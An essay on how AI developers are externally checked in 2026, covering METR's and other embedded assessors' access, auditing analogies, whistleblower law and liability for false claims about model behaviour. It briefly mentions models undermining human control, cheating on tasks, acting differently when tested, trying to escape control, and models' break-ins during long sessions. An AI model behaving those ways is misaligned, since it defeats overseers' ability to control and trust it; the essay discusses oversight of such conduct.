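In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how Anthropic trains its models. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

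On November 5, METR published its first large study under these conditions, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

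Anthropic still had a lot of control over the study. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders have good reason to want such a check, since eight states are suing OpenAI partly over an unfulfilled pledge about computing power for safety research.

Anthropic could also redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment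 about it.

Shareholders have to trust a financial auditor in much the same way, because they get a short opinion and never see the working papers. But a public body inspects those papers, and shareholders can sue the auditor if the opinion misleads them. METR has no such inspector. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation.

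Gyges doesn't think METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of the METR team, who declined it. Because of the offer, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

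Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a client that doesn't pay it. But METR also warned that criticizing redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Executives who had just approved the report would have had little reason to raise that doubt.

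### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of several of these agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
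| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
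| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Internals of models in training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any agreement. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI declined. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version and can hear complaints about the redactions.

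OpenAI can't demand that Apollo Research redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had tested a prompt change and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly essential to the agreement.

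Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible if publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify if the assessor has found that a public claim is false, because customers keep relying on it in the meantime. The company could withdraw the claim immediately and let the assessor publish the details later.

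Many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI hadn't met the commitment, but considered the assessors credible and was glad the company had let them in voluntarily.

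Advocates of broader access argue that an assessor who sees only the finished model can miss what happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of finished models could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

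### Whether anyone is checking the specs

None of the published scopes mentions adherence to OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Transluce's scope comes closest because it overlaps with the Model Spec's rules about deception and manipulation. Transluce cannot discuss internal models, but that would matter little for checking adherence to a spec, which mainly concerns models that the public uses. At Anthropic, Amodei's phrase "safety practices and commitments" could include the promise to be open about how Claude departs from the constitution, but METR's published reviews have covered severe risks and internal monitoring. No embedded assessor has announced plans to check whether ChatGPT flatters users or how Claude handles their files.

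Claims about severe risk are among the hardest to audit, even though it makes sense to examine the most dangerous behavior first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control.

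A figure for how closely a particular version of an assistant follows its spec is much easier to check. An embedded assessor could check it better than the researchers who have audited specs from outside, by sampling real conversations and confirming that testers used the same system prompt customers get. The assessor could also read OpenAI's training instructions to check that none contradicts the public Spec, which no outsider can do now.

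### How financial auditing handled the conflict

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. An auditor who objected to the accounts could therefore lose more than the audit fee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, hires the auditor, sets the fee and can end the contract. Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients bookkeeping, financial software design and several other services. The partner in charge must hand over the work after five years, and a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit in the previous year.

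The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

These changes didn't make audits reliably good. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. It deliberately inspects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million after its staff, with help from former PCAOB employees, secretly obtained lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. A developer that learned an assessor's test questions in advance could cheat in a similar way.

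There is fairly strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

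The AI agreements of 2026 copy parts of this system. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, and the board committee that receives Transluce's full report resembles an audit committee. But both developers still pick their assessors and set the limits of their work.

### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires, and in return would be protected from injury suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

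Ball argues that legislatures and agencies can't write good rules fast enough for models that change almost weekly, while several competing private bodies could try different methods and update them quickly. Ball would also have these bodies oversee the whole company, because the law can identify a company more reliably than it can identify a model whose weights keep changing. The protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to join voluntarily.

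The protection would not cover consumer protection law, so a certified developer could still be sued over a false claim about its chatbot. How far the protection reached would depend heavily on the meaning of "misuse". OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine broke its usage policies by discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and under a loosely written statute a certified company might use that argument to block a suit like the one his parents brought.

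AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, lists several versions of the idea that legislators have taken up. California's SB 813 would have offered protection from injury suits, but it failed in 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has gone furthest, enacting a law in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations. Their certificates would help a developer in court but wouldn't give it complete protection.

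The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. A certificate would also help a developer in lawsuits, as well as improve its reputation. Ball's plan relies on government oversight and includes safeguards against verifiers competing on leniency, but these would work only if officials were willing to discipline a verifier that the biggest developers liked. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judged the risk would lose money by judging it badly. A state could also keep the verifiers and assign them to developers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

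### Employees who report a false claim

Assessors depend on the company to show them the right records. Employees may know which records those are, but they risk losing their jobs, and sometimes valuable shares, if they speak up.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Employees are protected if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, even if it turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

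SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovers a false safety claim isn't covered, and neither is a contractor. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the right authority, so telling a journalist isn't protected. The law offers no reward for reporting.

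A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and the agency has paid out more than $2 billion in all. Under *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the federal law that created these awards protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act separately protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor.

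SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, for instance by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

### OpenAI's agreements with its staff

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI apologized, dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise. In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.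 Such terms would probably break SEC Rule 21F-17 even if they never stopped anyone from reporting.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements, introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers or violations of federal law. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

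In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. Violating a spec is usually legal too, because no general law requires a model to follow its developer's spec.

An employee who reports only that a model breaks its spec is therefore probably not protected. The employee may be protected if they also identify a public claim that the violation makes false. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any job who tell a government agency, or a manager with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

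| What a California employee reports | Probable protection |
|---|---|
| "The model flatters users, and our spec forbids that." | None, unless the employee reasonably believes it breaks a law |
| "The model flatters users, and our advertisements promise frank feedback." | The general statute, because deceptive advertising is illegal |
| "We gave investors a false adherence score." | The general statute, and federal law if the employee tells the SEC or, at a listed company, a supervisor |
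| "We skipped a test that our safety framework requires." | SB 53 for safety staff at a large developer, and the general statute for others |

A worried engineer who doesn't know what the marketing department has promised may not know which kind of report to make. A claims register open to all staff would help. A developer could also promise in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for reporting a spec violation in good faith, even if the violation is legal.

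## How liability changes what developers publish

Assessors and whistleblowers make it more likely that someone will discover a false claim about a model's behavior. A developer that expects this can improve the model until the claim is true, rewrite the claim to match the model, or delete the claim. Each option removes most of the legal risk. Improving the model helps users most but is often the most expensive, while deleting the claim takes almost no work.

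### The cost of each response

Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant asks before deleting a file at least 95% of the time, but in new tests it asks only 80% of the time. The claim brings in extra sales worth B a year. If the company leaves it up, a regulator or court may impose a penalty F with probability p, so the claim is worth B − pF on average. Improving the assistant keeps the sales but costs C, so it is worth B − C. Publishing the true figure is worth b − m, where b is a smaller benefit than B and m is the cost of measuring the figure properly, and saying nothing is worth zero.

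An honest claim can also be penalized, because an update can make it outdated or a judge can interpret it differently than the company did. If the chance of this is q, the company must also subtract the expected penalty, qF, from the value of improving the assistant or correcting the text.

The table uses invented figures: B is $20 million, b is $5 million, m is $1 million and p is 10%. The results are in millions of dollars a year.

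| Situation | Leave the false claim | Improve the assistant | Correct the text | Say nothing | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, $8 million repair | 19.9 | 12 | 4 | 0 | Leave it |
| $1.5 billion penalty, $8 million repair | −130 | 12 | 4 | 0 | Improve |
| $1.5 billion penalty, $60 million repair | −130 | −40 | 4 | 0 | Correct |
| $1.5 billion penalty, $8 million repair, and a 1% risk to honest claims | −130 | −3 | −11 | 0 | Say nothing |

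The main difficulty, shown in the bottom row, is that a penalty large enough to deter lying can also stop an honest company from publishing if the company expects courts or regulators to punish honest mistakes even occasionally. The arithmetic leaves out other reasons to publish, such as attracting staff and getting public comment. OpenAI and Anthropic both published specs when no law required it.

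The two penalties in the table match the maximums in California and EU law, although neither law covers an ordinary claim about deleting files. California's $1 million per violation is about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. At that level, the $8 million repair would never pay for itself, even if the state caught every false statement. The EU's 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue, and would justify the repair even if the chance of a penalty were only about 0.5%.

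Repeated violations narrow the gap between the expected fine and the cost of the repair. With a 10% chance of a penalty, fines would have to total $80 million to justify the repair. That would take 80 violations at California's maximum fine, or 28 in New York, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. Consumer law could produce larger totals. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, and if a court counted each of 100,000 users as one violation, the penalty would be $1 billion.

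For a listed company, a fall in the share price could cost far more than any of these fines. Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A 2% fall, about the size of GM's smallest drop over Cruise, would erase $30 billion. Shareholders would bear that loss, and the company would pay only what it owed in a judgment or settlement. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, according to its closing announcement, up from 980 million when the offering was priced. If the prospectus contained a material error and the price fell to 2% below $83, the buyers of those shares could claim up to about $1.9 billion.

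Executives who own many shares have a strong reason to avoid false claims that investors care about. They also have a reason to delay an honest correction, because the correction itself may lower the share price. Neither reason applies if the truth wouldn't affect the share price, as may well be the case with flattery or a chatbot's tone.

### Evidence from financial disclosure

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies that faced 827 securities class actions between 1996 and 2005. They found that after investors sued, the companies gave them less information, particularly the kind that could later be held against the companies. The lawsuits may not explain the whole decline, since a company in trouble often has less to say.

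Two other studies found that companies disclosed more when lawsuits became harder to bring. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) compared the forecasts of 523 computer and drug companies before and after Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protected forward-looking statements. More companies issued forecasts afterwards, and the increase was larger among those more likely to be sued. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) studied American states' restrictions on one type of shareholder lawsuit, which took effect in different years. Companies in states with the restrictions published more forecasts and more voluntary reports than companies elsewhere.

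Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) examined three legal changes that raised or lowered companies' risk of being sued, and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk fell. The drop was mainly in forecasts of bad news. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to warn investors early, because an early warning limits how many people buy at an inflated price.

These findings are compatible if liability discourages promises and encourages warnings. AI developers would then publish fewer promises such as "our assistant asks before deleting a file" and more warnings that models make mistakes. Whether readers learned anything from the warnings would depend on how specific the warnings were.

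Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the warnings that companies publish about risks to their business. When the warnings were voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit disclosed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. After the SEC made the warnings compulsory in 2005, companies at lower risk caught up, and the high-risk companies' warnings were no longer more informative than other companies'. Compulsory disclosure seems to have raised the minimum without helping readers pick out the riskiest companies.

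Courts and regulators may encourage boilerplate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault risk warnings that were long and generic. In 2020 the SEC tried to reduce general risk disclosure, but most companies kept their extensive warnings, according to a critique in Corporate Compliance Insights. But investors seem to value detail. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly when companies' warnings included specific names, dates and amounts more often.

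Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to judge a document by its length. Its risk factors section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to figures Mills published. It filled more than twice as many pages as SpaceX's 38 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It was also longer than in an earlier confidential draft, according to a Reuters report cited in Almazora (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

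Mills called the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz thought such filings were mostly "repetitious boilerplate", though with parts that deserve attention. Both descriptions fit. The filing disclosed that the four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and that the company had delayed training its next base model for more than a month to improve security. Investors can use those facts but have to find them among tens of thousands of words about what might happen.

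### Who would bear the liability

One objection to enforcing specs is that only the developers that publish them would be at risk. xAI had no spec that Grok's antisemitic comments could violate, while OpenAI's published rules on self-harm gave Adam Raine's parents evidence for their suit. Another company might decide that it is safer not to publish a spec.

Anthropic has told investors that its position on AI safety could bring it "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The warning suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that regulators treat outspoken developers more harshly.

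Developers that keep publishing could make their rules vaguer. A court can test whether an assistant followed the rule that it "must not encourage or enable self-harm" far more easily than a rule that it "should respond with care", which gives the court almost nothing to test. Chan worries that publishing adherence scores would also make rules vaguer, which suggests that the pressure could arise even without fines. The evidence on sued companies supports that fear, but only by analogy, because a forecast mainly informs investors, while a spec also guides a developer's own staff, who need it to be precise. A developer might therefore keep a detailed spec for its staff and publish a vague one.

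The opposing view is that an unenforced claim can be worse than no claim. Chan points out that without evidence of adherence, people may trust a model that ignores its spec or avoid one that follows it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes a similar point about system cards in its analysis of *SB 53* (2025). The cards vary so much in detail that a reader can wrongly conclude that one developer's models are safer than another's.

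The same analysis cites a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The comparison, from a group of experts advising California, is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for punishing false statements, because a company that conceals a danger by saying nothing about it hasn't made a false statement.

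Silence may also protect a developer less than its lawyers expect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) takes its main legal example from a 1932 case, in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping it with a working radio, although few tugboats had one. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer to reasonable safety practices that it never promised to follow. Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible company's legal exposure, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said the same about nuclear plants. That seems right for a company whose records show it looked for faults and fixed them, but records showing that it knew of a fault and did nothing would help the plaintiff.

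The objection about vagueness applies most strongly to rules about what a model should do, which a company can easily rewrite. It applies less to a test score in an advertisement. If liability led a company to withdraw a score it couldn't support, customers would lose very little.

### The safe harbor for forward-looking statements

American securities law has a rule meant to protect candid statements about the future. The SEC's first version, from 1979, protected forecasts that a company made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. In *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994), the SEC asked for comments on how well the rule was working. Congress concluded that it wasn't working well, because companies could rarely use it to end a lawsuit early. Judges usually can't decide whether a company acted in good faith until both sides have exchanged evidence, which is expensive.

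The 1995 act gives companies two main ways to defeat an investor's suit over a forward-looking statement. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. It is also protected if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, and proving recklessness isn't enough. The protection covers listed companies against private suits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

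The act expressly covers plans and objectives for a company's products, so it could cover much of a listed developer's spec. "Our next assistant will ask before deleting any file" would qualify if the company also explained what might prevent this, but the present-tense version, "Our assistant asks before deleting any file", would not, because it describes what the product does now. The appeals court for the western states held in *In re Quality Systems* (2017) that when a sentence mixes a forecast with a present fact, the safe harbor doesn't protect the factual part.

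The rule encourages companies to attach a standard warning to a forecast they don't believe. The same court held in *In re Cutera* (2010) that adequate warnings protect a forecast regardless of what the speaker knew. The requirement that warnings be meaningful limits this abuse, and *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, therefore advises companies to review their standard wording regularly. A good warning from a developer would be "In tests last month the new model deleted files without asking in 20% of cases," rather than "AI is unpredictable."

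Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, because investors know little about the company and the temptation to exaggerate is greatest. Some companies seemed to have found a way around the exclusion by merging with a listed shell company, known as a SPAC. Lawyers disagreed over whether the safe harbor covered forecasts made in these mergers (Kaplan Fox, 2023), and in 2024 the SEC adopted a rule to exclude them.

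A law review article, *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, questions the safe harbor's exclusion of IPOs because of how much it keeps companies from saying when they go public. This matters for AI developers because a prospectus may be the most closely read account of its models that a developer ever publishes. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). Under the current exclusion, its lawyers will have good reason to fill the prospectus with warnings and leave out plans for safer models.

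SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants to reform the separate rules on what companies may say while preparing to go public (Insurance Journal, *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs*, 2026). The changes could let OpenAI say more before its offering, but wouldn't protect it if what it said was wrong.

### Other ways to protect candor

A good-faith defense reduces the risk to honest claims. If it cut that risk in the table from 1% to 0.1%, improving the assistant would be worth $10.5 million a year and correcting the text $2.5 million, so both would be better than silence. But executives could abuse the defense by deliberately not asking for test results, so that they can sincerely believe a false statement. SB 53 guards against this by also requiring the statement to be reasonable. Legislators could go further and require the company to prove what it checked before making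 the statement.

Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that promptly correct their own false claims. Without a reduction, a company that discovers such a claim has a strong incentive to keep quiet. If silence carries a 10% chance of a penalty and reporting the error makes one nearly certain, the reduced penalty has to be less than a tenth of the full one before reporting lowers the company's expected penalty. The SEC has considered self-reporting and cooperation in its enforcement decisions since 2001, but doesn't promise a fixed reduction. A large reduction could tempt a developer to launch a model with a bold claim, collect the sales and then correct the claim. To prevent that, regulators could reduce the penalty only if the company acted within days of discovering the error, and still take away what it had earned from the claim.

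Neither measure helps if a company can avoid all risk by publishing nothing. If publication is mandatory, the company can be penalized for publishing nothing. In the bottom row of the table, a penalty of just over $3 million a year would be enough to make improving the assistant the better choice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that the filing contained little about the risks to people other than investors, and he proposes a second prospectus to cover them.

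Companies can satisfy a duty to publish with pages of generic text, as many do with risk factors. SB 53 leaves room for this because it only requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic. A narrower duty would be harder to evade. For example, a law could require developers to publish the failure rate for each of a few important behaviors, along with the version tested, the date and the number of tests. Developers would then be tempted to choose easy tests, so someone else would have to write or at least check them.

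Finally, the law could treat intentions and factual claims separately. A developer would be liable for a stated intention only if it was insincere, and for a factual claim if it was false and the developer hadn't taken reasonable care. The SEC's 2024 climate disclosure rules made a similar distinction, with a safe harbor that protected companies' targets and plans but not historical facts. *SEC Climate Disclosure Rules* (2024) explains that Congress authorized the agency to extend the safe harbor to other forward-looking statements. The SEC suspended the climate rules within weeks, after opponents sued, so they provide no evidence of how companies would have responded.

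This separation would let a developer publish an ambitious spec without guaranteeing that its models meet it. But it would also encourage companies to rewrite factual claims as aims. "Our assistant asks before deleting a file" could become "we design our assistant to ask", which many customers would take to mean the same thing. A regulator could judge such statements as the FTC judges advertisements, by the overall impression they give a reasonable customer. It could also require a developer that advertises an aim to publish its latest result on that aim alongside it, or to state that it has none.
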